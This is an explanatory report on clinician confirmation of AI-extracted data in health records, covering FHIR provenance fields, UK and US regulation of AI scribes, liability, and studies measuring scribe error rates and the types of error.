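# Clinician confirmation of AI-extracted data in electronic health records: how one-click review fails and what audits show

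## How an AI extraction becomes part of a medical record

An electronic health record is the computer file that a hospital or medical practice keeps on each patient. It holds free text, such as visit notes, and structured lists of diagnoses, drugs, allergies, test results and measurements. Clinicians and clerks have long filled it in by typing, dictating and choosing from menus. AI software now does part of that work by picking out clinical facts from the audio of a consultation or the text of a letter and suggesting them as entries.

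In extraction, software turns speech, a letter or an existing record into specific clinical facts. Each fact is a suggestion until a person accepts, edits or rejects it, a step called confirmation. A draft visit note is also a suggestion until someone confirms it. The signed record is the version in the patient's file after confirmation. Vendors and health services rely on confirmation as the main safeguard against the software's mistakes. In one-click review, a single click accepts one suggestion or a whole batch, with no evidence required that anyone checked.

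Some suggestions come from ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note from the conversation. Others come from tools that read incoming letters, scanned documents, or records from another hospital. Still others come from tools that read what is already in the patient's record. Epic's software, for example, picks findings out of radiology reports for follow-up, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*. Oracle announced in March 2026 that its tool for hospital stays uses notes from previous days when it drafts a new one.

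AI-extracted data can go into the narrative note, the problem list (the running list of a patient's diagnoses and concerns), the medication and allergy lists, orders for tests and prescriptions, flowsheets (timed grids of measurements), and billing codes. Most of these consist of discrete fields, which are coded or numeric entries that other software can act on.

### From a hospital letter to the problem list

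In an invented example, a general practice receives a two-page letter from a hospital clinic about a 54-year-old woman who had complained of thirst and tiredness. The first page lists her high blood pressure and the tablet she takes for it, ramipril 5 mg daily. On the second page, the consultant has written "Diabetes excluded (HbA1c 38 mmol/mol)" and asked the practice to repeat the test in a year. The HbA1c blood test reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and 38 is normal. The practice's software reads the letter and suggests adding diabetes to her problem list.

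The process starts with capture, in this case by a scanner. A results sheet left in the envelope never enters the system. A microphone in a consulting room picks up the words but misses the rash, the nod and the number that the doctor read silently off a screen. A doctor confirming the note of her own consultation can at least compare it with what she remembers, while someone processing hospital letters usually has only the page to check against.

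Clinicians may also confirm a note late, which makes their memory of the visit a weaker source for checking it. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (2025), studied a pilot at the University of Chicago in which clinicians recorded visits on their own phones with Abridge's AI scribe and could then review the generated note and transfer it to the record. Half of the scribe users took more than 17 hours on average to close the record of a visit. That was quicker than before the pilot, but many were still finishing notes the next day, after seeing other patients.

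Next, text recognition turns the image into characters, or speech recognition turns audio into a transcript. Text recognition often loses columns, crossings-out, ticks in boxes and notes in the margin, and a transcript can lose who was speaking. The reviewer can still check the scan or recording if the practice has kept it and the product gives access to it.

In the example, the error occurs during extraction, when the program picks out the word "diabetes" but drops the word "excluded". Besides negation, extraction can lose information about time (a disease the patient had as a child), certainty ("possible angina") and person (her mother's diabetes). The resulting item is one or two words long and does not show that the original text had a qualifier.

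The software then maps the item to a code in a terminology such as SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical concepts. Mapping can add precision that the source never had. For example, a program that needs a type of diabetes may pick type 2 because it is the most common. Record systems commonly exchange data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format from the standards body HL7 International. FHIR allows codes for negated conditions, but according to *Resource Condition*, HL7's specification of a diagnosis entry, electronic records generally do not assert conditions that a patient does not have. The main exception is a diagnosis that somebody believed and later evidence ruled out. So if nobody had ever recorded diabetes for this woman, her problem list should not mention it. Software built to fill a problem list therefore has hardly any place to record that a patient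 does not have diabetes, though it has an obvious place to record the disease.

In the next step, staging, the system holds the coded item in a queue outside the record, with a patient, a date and a target list attached. Items from different pages appear side by side, without their surrounding sentences unless the designers chose to keep them. FHIR stores the date a condition began separately from the date it was recorded, which a computer often generates. If the onset date is left empty, a later reader sees only when the system processed the letter.

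At the display stage, the reviewer sees a prompt such as "Diabetes mellitus: add to problem list?", perhaps among five other lines. The product and its settings determine whether the consultant's sentence appears beside the suggestion or the reviewer has to open the scanned letter and find it on page two.

Confirmation also doesn't record how the clinician decided. The entry is the same whether they read both pages or neither before clicking. The audit log, which automatically lists who opened, changed or signed what and when, may show that someone opened the letter, but it cannot show that they read the sentence. After the click, the system writes the entry to the record. A colleague who opens the file then sees "Diabetes mellitus, active" with a clinician's name attached, and other programs begin to use the entry.

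### How current products present suggestions

Epic, the largest record vendor in the United States according to Healthcare Dive, launched its own scribe, AI Charting, for doctors in February 2026 and for nurses in March (Southwick, 2026, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*). It drafts visit notes and suggests orders from the conversation. The orders go into a queue for the clinician "to verify, edit as needed, and sign", according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. For nurses, it drafts flowsheet entries, so the bedside conversation feeds discrete fields directly.

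Microsoft's Dragon Copilot works both inside Epic and as a separate application. In the version for nurses, Microsoft (2025) describes spoken data going into supported flowsheets, which the nurse then reviews and files in Epic's phone app or on the desktop. *Dragon DAX Copilot Overview*, a training deck for doctors, describes a similar sequence for the predecessor product: the doctor records on the phone, waits for an alert that the note and orders are ready, validates each section of the note, and signs. When Dragon Copilot is used as a separate application, the clinician transfers text through the clipboard. Microsoft's *Work with orders* tells the clinician to press "Copy all" and paste, or to copy orders one at a time or by tick box. It also notes that the pasted text automatically takes the font of the receiving application. To anyone reading the record later, the pasted text therefore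 looks like text the doctor typed.

Oracle added order drafting to its clinical AI agent in the United States in February 2026. The agent listens to the appointment and, according to Oracle, drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reports that the orders go to the physician for review and approval. DBTA's *Oracle Health Boosts Clinical AI Agent with New Capabilities* reports that by August the agent also suggested charge codes for billing, which clinicians "review and confirm" in the same workflow as the orders.

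Vendors use much the same verbs for confirmation (verify, review, edit, confirm, sign), but the physical actions differ considerably. A reviewer sees different things when signing a queued prescription, filing a grid of measurements or pasting a block of text, and "Copy all" moves every order with one press. Some products keep the source close by. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot learning library* has a topic on moving between the note and the transcript, and a caution that the available features depend on how each organization has set up the product. Two hospitals that buy the same software may therefore have rather different confirmation steps.

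### A wrong code and a wrong sentence

If the software had instead put its mistake into a draft note, as the sentence "The patient has diabetes," the next doctor to read it would also see a normal HbA1c and no diabetes drugs in the file, and might well question it. If nobody read the note, probably nothing would happen. But other software can act on a discrete field without anyone reading it. For example, a program that invites diabetic patients to eye screening checks for the diabetes code and sends the letter if it is present.

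Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a case in London in which a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but a summary in his record listed chest pain and probable angina, type 2 diabetes, and several drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The summary was marked as generated by Annie, a document tool from Anima Health. It presumably led to the invitation, though Nolan does not establish the exact link. A nurse taking a routine blood sample questioned the diagnosis, and she and the man found the entry. An NHS representative said that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human reviews every document before filing.

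An error in a discrete field also spreads. Slides from the National Academies show a chain linking a scribe's note to the problem list, a disease registry and an analytics database, under the line "An AI error in one note is not one error." The effect of an error also depends on the field. In FHIR, an allergy recorded only as a condition is not enough for decision support, the software that warns prescribers; HL7 requires a separate allergy entry. A false penicillin allergy could therefore trigger warnings if it is in the allergy list but not if it is recorded only as a condition. A false entry can even replace a true one. HL7 tells implementers to remove the statement "no known problems" from a list when they add a problem such as diabetes. If the patient really had no known problems, accepting a wrong suggestion would also delete that correct statement.

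Narrative errors can still cause harm. Months later, another extraction tool may turn a wrong sentence in a signed note into a code, which the clinician's signature then appears to support. Errors in coded data are easier to find because a practice can search for them. In a few minutes, it can list every patient who has a diabetes code but no supporting blood result. To find a false sentence, a person or another program has to read the notes.

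### Marks of status and origin in FHIR

FHIR has fields that could warn a later reader about the diabetes entry. Most of them are optional.

The first place to look is the verification status of a diagnosis. HL7's *ConditionVerificationStatus* defines the values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | Not enough diagnostic or clinical evidence to treat the condition as confirmed |
| Provisional (a kind of unconfirmed) | A tentative diagnosis, still under consideration |
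| Differential (a kind of unconfirmed) | One of several competing diagnoses that guide further tests and early treatment |
| Confirmed | Enough diagnostic or clinical evidence to treat the condition as confirmed |
| Refuted | Diagnostic and clinical evidence has ruled the condition out |
| Entered in error | The statement was a mistake and is not valid |

A verification status of "confirmed" means that evidence supports the diagnosis, and clicking "accept" adds no such evidence. A system that sets the status to "confirmed" whenever someone accepts a suggestion therefore confuses acceptance of the suggestion with evidence of the disease. FHIR's current release requires a clinical status (such as active or resolved), and HL7 attaches a warning if a problem-list entry gives it as "unknown", but the verification status can be left empty. A system can therefore record that the diabetes is active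 without recording how sure anyone is that the patient has it. Another optional field can point to the supporting evidence, which in the example would be the consultant's letter.

Provenance usually means stored information on where an entry came from, but in FHIR it is also the name of a record type. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines it as an account of the activity that created, revised, deleted or signed a version of an entry, including the people, organizations or devices that took part and the inputs they used. The application that makes the change prepares this record. A related type, AuditEvent, overlaps with Provenance but is created as each event occurs, even when someone only reads a record, often by the system answering the request. For the diabetes entry, Provenance could show that software proposed the code from a particular letter and that a named doctor verified it, while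 AuditEvent could show that the doctor opened the file at 17:42. Under HL7's guide to the life cycle of records, every entry has an AuditEvent, new or changed content also has a Provenance record, and the original entry is preserved when someone amends it.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide at the trial-use stage, requires systems that follow it to label every entry that AI has produced or altered, even in part, with the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). Systems can also label an individual element, such as the diagnosis code inside a longer report. An earlier build of the guide recommended labels but did not require them, on the ground that they could have adverse effects in some uses. Provenance remains optional, so an entry without it may still have involved AI.

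HL7 states that the compulsory label, AIAST, does not indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output or how much of the entry came from AI. That information belongs in the optional Provenance record. In one of HL7's worked examples, which is close to the invented letter, AI reads a PDF of laboratory results into coded entries, and the Provenance record lists the AI system as author and a human as verifier. A ballot version of the guide also defined a code, listed by HL7 as CLINAST_AIRPT, for content that a clinician "has reviewed and asserted" after an AI system reported it. cognovis' *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026), a software profile for German medical practices, has separate codes for "human-reviewed" and "human-approved".

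HL7's earlier build suggested that readers might give AI results less scrutiny once a human has verified them, which is reasonable if the human really checked. If a system marks a result as verified at every click, the mark makes later readers less careful even when no one has looked at the letter. The guide also offers no way to detect AI content. It relies on marks that HL7 describes as "declarative statements made by the producing system", and it does not yet cover older HL7 formats. Text that a doctor pastes in through the clipboard will probably arrive unmarked.

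### The four outcomes of a confirmation

Both the suggestion that reaches the reviewer and the entry after review can be either right or wrong. The invented letter can illustrate the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and caught | The reviewer rejects a wrong suggestion or puts it right | She reads page two and rejects "diabetes" |
| Wrong and missed | The wrong content enters the record | She accepts "diabetes" |
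| Right and kept | The correct content enters the record | She accepts ramipril 5 mg |
| Right and spoiled | The reviewer rejects a correct suggestion or makes it wrong | She misreads the scan and changes 5 mg to 10 mg |

A review is judged by whether the record is correct afterwards, regardless of the reviewer's effort or intention. A reviewer who changes "diabetes" to "prediabetes" may have edited the suggestion and still missed the error. The London case also counts as a miss. According to the NHS representative whom Nolan quoted, a member of staff noticed the mistake and began a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original.

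The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers reject or correct at confirmation. Because it doesn't count correct suggestions, the catch rate alone can make a reviewer look better than they are. A reviewer who rejected every suggestion would have a catch rate of 100%, despite also rejecting all the correct ones.

A residual error is an error that remains in the signed record after confirmation. Each wrong suggestion that the reviewer misses leaves at least one. Spoiled suggestions also leave errors, but the reviewer introduces those. The number of residual errors depends on both the number of wrong suggestions and the catch rate, so inaccurate extraction with an attentive reviewer can leave more of them than accurate extraction with an inattentive one.

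Omissions, which are clinically relevant facts in the source that are missing from the suggestion, are hard to classify under the scheme. If the consultant asked for a repeat test in a year and the software suggests nothing about it, the reviewer has nothing to accept or reject, and the request can drop out of the record without anyone deciding to leave it out. If a draft note leaves out the request, the whole note counts as a wrong suggestion, which the reviewer can correct by adding the missing sentence. A count based only on coded suggestions would miss the omission.

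Record systems can store which button the reviewer pressed, but they do not store whether the suggestion was right. The log shows the same acceptance for ramipril as for diabetes, so the only way to check whether each was correct is to go back to the letter.

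## What the person who confirms is required to check

Somebody had to go back to the hospital letter to find out whether "diabetes" belonged on the woman's problem list. Official guidance rarely spells out that step. Perhaps the most usable standard comes from the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, which tells clinicians to confirm that the information an AI scribe captured is "true, accurate, and complete". *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) quotes it in a comparison of official documents from several countries.

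Under that standard, a reviewer checking the letter would have to reject a diabetes entry as untrue, correct a ramipril dose of 50 mg to 5 mg, and add the repeat blood test if the software had left it out. Checking for completeness takes the most work, because the reviewer can notice a missing fact only by reading the source.

### What official guidance means by verification

Atiku analyzed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and health services, and stopped searching on 10 May 2026. Only 13 deal directly with AI scribes or AI-written notes. The other 61 cover related topics such as privacy, medical devices and public-sector AI. In those 13, the clinician's check is the central safeguard against the software's errors, but the organizations that issued them mean different things by it.

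The Australasian institute treats verification as a matter of authorship, in which the clinician vouches for the note as their own. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care treats it as a matter of record quality and holds the clinician responsible for a summary's accuracy. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Manitoba, which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, makes it a professional duty to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants organizations to have the content reviewed for accuracy before entry and to use software that flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure. Careless confirmation could therefore count as a doctor's professional failing in Manitoba, while in Ontario it could count as a hospital's failure to control its records.

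The bodies also warn of different errors. The Australian Commission mentions invented diagnoses, treatment steps added or left out, and confusion between "medication" and "mediation". Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warns that "does" can turn into "does not". A reviewer checking for invented diagnoses might need to read only the list of diagnoses, but one checking for a changed "does" has to read every sentence.

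Atiku finds much less guidance on how to do the checking. The guidance seldom specifies how long a review should take or what evidence of it should remain. It also doesn't say whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's own account. Some of those sources may not last long. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, tells patients that the system automatically deletes their information once the documentation is complete. This protects privacy, but anyone who doubts the note a month later will probably have no recording to check.

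These findings have limits. Atiku coded the documents alone and, on rereading them, removed 344 of the 714 initial codings, which suggests both care and a good deal of room for judgment. The selection rules also excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which may include more detailed instructions. Still, the guidance that English hospitals and practices are supposed to follow has this gap.

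NHS England first issued its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025. The current third version tells organizations to ensure that users "review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". Organizations should also audit the finished documentation and train staff in their continuing responsibility to revise the output. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, among the risks organizations need to reduce. The guidance doesn't set a method or a minimum time for the review.

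It does give buyers good questions to put to suppliers. Can the user see the transcript after the software has produced the note? Can they review the suggested codes, and do they control what the product writes into other systems? How long does the supplier keep the audio? The answers largely determine whether even a clinician with plenty of time could meet the Australasian standard.

### Whether UK scribes are medical devices

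Sources disagree on whether software that summarizes consultations is a medical device, mainly because the official answer changed. In April 2025, according to Atiku, NHS England thought generative summarizing was likely to make a product a medical device, but plain transcription was unlikely to. NHS Scotland was firmer three months later, placing summarizing tools in at least Class I, the lowest-risk category of device. *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that earlier guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, also treated software as a device if it summarized consultations for entry into the record.

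The MHRA clarified in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, that in Great Britain a product is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarizes a consultation, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* dates the guidance to August and mentions only transcription as exempt, but the MHRA's examples also include summaries, letters and suggested codes.

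One product turns information from a consultation into structured data for problem lists, medication lists and order sets, which a clinician reviews, edits and confirms. The MHRA does not count this product as a device, provided the manufacturer does not intend it to derive or recommend anything new. Another exempt product suggests clinical codes by matching terms used in the conversation, without deducing a diagnosis.

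A tool designed to infer "type 2" when the doctor said only "diabetes" would seem to fall outside that last example. A tool that did so by mistake would not become a medical device for that reason alone, because the MHRA looks at the manufacturer's intended purpose and does not treat an unintended output as a new purpose in itself. It does expect manufacturers to reduce the risk of such outputs through design before relying on warnings.

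Clinician review is not enough to keep a product out of medical device law. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician reviews them and the screen carries a disclaimer. An ordinary summarizing scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An agent that saves transcripts without review and then orders tests on its own is also a device, according to the MHRA. The MHRA gives no example of a scribe that files unreviewed notes and does nothing else, so the status of such a product is less certain.

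The MHRA's guidance covers only voice products, so a maker of software that reads scanned hospital letters has to apply the general definition of a medical device. EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland. The MHRA also cautions that its guidance is not a definitive statement of the law.

The classification matters to the reviewer because it affects the supplier's duties. NHS England explains that device manufacturers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppliers of exempt scribes don't have those duties under device law, but DCB0129, an English clinical safety standard, still requires them to verify that their products are safe.

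### Review in US federal and California law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether software makes a proper review possible. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside device law. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support the professional's decision without replacing their judgment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software.

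The FDA recommends that developers meet that condition by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how it works and how they tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the FDA thinks the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review, and it notes that urgency makes automation bias worse. A clinician with forty suggestions to clear before the next patient also has little time to review each one, although the FDA is addressing urgent clinical decisions, not crowded schedules.

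All of this applies to the software, not to the doctor's duty when signing a note, and much the same is true of the separate exemption for patient records. According to FDA's *Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records*, software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart is not a device if it meets three conditions. One is that health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, so review is only one of several ways to meet that condition. Drafting a new note from a conversation is also not clearly one of the exempt functions.

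*California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (California Legislature, 2024) applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) described this exemption as covering written communications. Doctors who break the law answer to that board or its osteopathic counterpart.

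The law covers messages to patients, not entries in the record, but a scribe's draft can easily become a letter. If a doctor approves the letter without reading it, the exemption does not apply and the patient should get the disclaimer. The clinic's software may well leave the disclaimer out, because it has recorded only that the doctor approved the letter.

### Whether "draft" moves the risk to the clinician

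Atiku's main argument is about the "drafting fiction", a convention in which everyone treats AI-written text as provisional until a clinician authenticates it and it becomes a professional record. The term does not imply bad faith. The convention lets a hospital reassure patients that a person checks every note, and it gives regulators somebody to hold responsible. But if the hospital provides no time, method or source material for the check, the clinician ends up answering for the software's errors.

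The most obvious objection is that long before AI, clinicians signed text that others had prepared, such as typed dictation and templates, and were responsible for the result. Atiku accepts this but replies that generative software writes fluent, plausible text whose errors do not look like typing errors. That seems right, and it makes the text harder to check, even though the signature means the same thing as before.

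The MHRA's decision, made after Atiku's search closed, strengthens the argument. Each of its exempt examples includes review by a clinician, and the exemption relieves the supplier of device duties. The Royal College of Physicians warns in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that responsibility for inaccurate notes will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. It also notes that suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The MHRA's treatment of reviewed diagnoses shows, however, that a supplier can't escape device law just by calling its output a draft.

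Regulators have a reasonable case for leaving responsibility with the signer. The Medical Council of New Zealand says that AI is "not a substitute" for clinical judgment and that a doctor cannot transfer their registration to an AI system. A regulator can discipline a doctor but has no comparable power over software. Product approval also can't show whether the software caught the word "excluded" in a particular letter, so somebody has to check each note, and the clinician who held the consultation is usually best placed to do it. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) quotes the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, giving a more practical reason for drawing the line, which is that the NHS, suppliers and clinicians had asked where it was.

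The case is strongest for a doctor who signs the note minutes after the visit. It is weaker for one who signs the next day, as many users did in the Chicago pilot, and weaker still for someone processing a letter about a consultation they never attended. It also doesn't justify letting the hospital set a schedule with no time for review. The regulators and Atiku can both be right, since Atiku's objection is to the conditions in which people sign, not to who signs.

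Atiku studied what official bodies wrote and did not count lawsuits or disciplinary cases, so the study can't show whether clinicians have actually borne more blame. The documents support the claim that clinicians have taken on extra checking work and remain professionally responsible for the result. They don't show that clinicians also bear the financial cost, which in England may well fall on the organization.

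### Who may confirm, and who answers for a missed error

The rules name different people as reviewers:

| Rule or guidance | Who reviews |
|---|---|
| MHRA, exempt voice products | A clinician |
| NHS England, scribe guidance | The product's "users"; its training advice refers to practitioners |
| FDA, decision-support exemption | A health care professional, who must be able to review the basis |
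| FDA, patient-record exemption | A health care professional or someone working under their supervision |
| California Legislature, AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider |

A doctor fits all of these descriptions, and a nurse generally does too when working within their role, for instance when filing bedside measurements. For administrators, it depends on the description. NHS England's word "users" does not exclude them, and the FDA's record exemption allows for supervised staff, but in California an unlicensed administrator's review would not remove the need for a disclaimer. A British practice that gives administrators the queue from a voice product departs from the use described in the MHRA's examples, although the MHRA addresses manufacturers and does not set staffing rules.

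An administrator can often tell whether a letter contains the words "diabetes excluded", but deciding whether "possible angina" belongs on a problem list takes clinical judgment. A sensible division of work would let administrators confirm what they can match word for word and pass everything else to a clinician.

If the reviewer misses an error and a patient is harmed, the clinician who signed may have to answer to a professional regulator. The hospital or practice may have to pay compensation because it has a non-delegable duty of care, which means it remains responsible for the patient's care even when staff or contractors do the work. NHS England warns that liability may default to the organization if nobody can establish who else is liable, or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover. The organization can still take legal action against the supplier, and NHS England advises it to set out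 each side's liability in the contract.

NHS England calls liability in this area "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law, so the outcome of any one claim is hard to predict. Clinicians who use an AI scribe without their employer's approval probably take the greatest personal risk. Atiku quotes a testing report from an NHS digital center in south west England that places liability for a non-compliant product on the deploying organization or the individual user. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check first that their organization has approved the product.

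If an administrator at the woman's practice had accepted "diabetes", a claim would most likely be made against the practice, which chose the software and decided who would check its suggestions. The consultant's letter was correct, and administrators usually have no professional registration to lose.

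## What errors reach the review screen

Some other extraction errors are much easier to spot on a screen than the word "excluded" missing from a hospital letter. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) sorts errors into four classes. An omission leaves out a detail, such as which ear the doctor examined. An addition puts in something that doesn't belong. Many additions are fabrications (also called hallucinations), which nothing in the source supports, such as the hospital at "456 Care Road" in the London patient's record. A wrong value, which Biro calls "wrong output", misstates something in the source, as when 5 mg of ramipril becomes 50 mg. Misplaced text is accurate but sits under the wrong heading or has no bearing on the visit.

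Biro's team turned transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's, with one of two commercial AI scribes running. The scribes produced 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%), an average of nearly three per note across all 44. The two products made similar numbers of errors, 66 and 61, but omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while misplaced text made up 6% and 25%, respectively.

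Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, because they have to remember what is missing, while a false statement is visible on the screen. The residents had just read the conversation aloud, which gave them an advantage over a doctor who signs the next day. The test was also small, and people reading from scripts speak more uniformly than doctors and patients in a real visit.

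### Errors that change what the record means

The four classes are too broad to tell a reviewer where to look. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, sorted errors from three commercial scribes into narrower groups. Six kinds matter most for a patient's record, and each of these examples comes from their study:

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
|---|---|---|
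| Lost or reversed negation | The patient reported inflamed knees, and the doctor found swelling and redness | The patient denies swelling and redness |
| Plan recorded as done | The patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception | ECG performed in clinic today |
| History recorded as examination | On the telephone, the doctor explained that an examination was impossible | A physical examination section describing the rash |
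| Illness given to the wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Wrong drug or dose | The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Unknown filled with an invented specific | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | Aspirin allergy |

A sentence with a negation error is still fluent and on the right topic, so a reviewer who skims to check that the note covers the knees, for example, can miss the error.

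When a note records a plan as done, the plan may never be carried out. A colleague who reads that the patient has had an ECG, for example, has no reason to book one. The scribes made the same mistake with prescriptions. In one consultation, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as issued.

Two of the three scribes wrote up examinations for telephone calls in which no examination could have taken place. This error matters because later readers trust an examination more than a patient's description. If a patient's report of a red rash appears under "Examination", readers may assume that a clinician saw the rash and be less likely to consider another diagnosis.

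The family-history errors all came from one consultation and one product, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how often it does. Recording the grandmother's cancer as the mother's could change an estimate of the patient's risk. If a scribe recorded it as the patient's, her record would show a cancer she never had.

Drug errors can look like ordinary prescriptions. One scribe turned Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Another recorded a prescription for up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day as "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the prescribed maximum. Doctors commonly prescribe both cetirizine and the lower paracetamol dose, so a reviewer has to know what the doctor said to spot the error.

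Invented details vary most in how easily a reviewer can spot them. One scribe could not make out a patient's name and called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, which most clinicians would notice immediately. Others are easier to miss. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe concluded that she was vegetarian. The invented aspirin allergy is far more dangerous, because the patient had chest pain and a doctor who believed the entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

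One group of errors fitted none of the published categories that Fox and colleagues used. For example, a doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. A search for invented content or missing negatives could miss this error, because the doctor had mentioned the splint and had not negated it in any ordinary way.

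### The August 2026 census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recordings of British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, including 30 in which they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two versions of each note. One consultation produced a note from Scribe C only, so there were 565 notes in all.

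AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error in each of 11 passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check further. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every one of these using the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject an error if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained, or about one in ten.

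Those 618 findings include duplicates, because two passes could report the same error. One method of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates do not affect the number of notes with at least one verified error, which was 177, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The largest group, with 111 findings, involved allergies and medication lists. The next largest, with 93, was invented names and sexes. None of the products had access to a patient record, and a scribe with access might have avoided many of the identity errors. The researchers therefore also calculated the rate without invented identities and dates, and 24.8% of notes still had an error.

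The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, partly because Scribe A did not process audio. The planted details do not explain the overall result, since the consultations containing them had a rate of only 18.3%, while the British recordings had the highest rate, 43.4%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. As a control, the researchers had mixed in 13 findings that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine as well. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with anything that someone had flagged. The test cannot separate these two explanations.

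### How the counting standard changes the result

Fox and colleagues tested how much the strict instruction mattered by having Claude Opus 5 judge 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, again under a lenient instruction. The model was now to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

| Who judged, and how | Possible errors upheld | Sampled notes with at least one |
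|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes with an error ran from 28% to 97%, although the notes and the possible errors were the same. Even with the same strict instruction, changing the model roughly doubled the share. Fox and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as the true rate. For someone at the confirmation step, the lenient standard is arguably more relevant, since it counts what a reviewer would want to fix before signing. By that standard, almost every draft needs some correction. The strict figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of how many drafts contain an error that is hard to dismiss.

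Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), who have ties to a vendor, in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If errors fell independently at that rate, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one, which is close to the figure of one note in three. A supplier and a critic could therefore accurately quote very different error rates for the same notes.

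The strict standard also explains much of why omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified findings in the census, against 54% to 86% of errors in earlier studies with human reviewers. The models upheld 24.6% of the alleged fabrications they checked but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions, because proving that a statement is false is easier than proving that a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The gap nearly disappears when measured by the share of notes with omissions, which was 15.4% in the census and 18% when physicians assessed their own AI drafts in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026).

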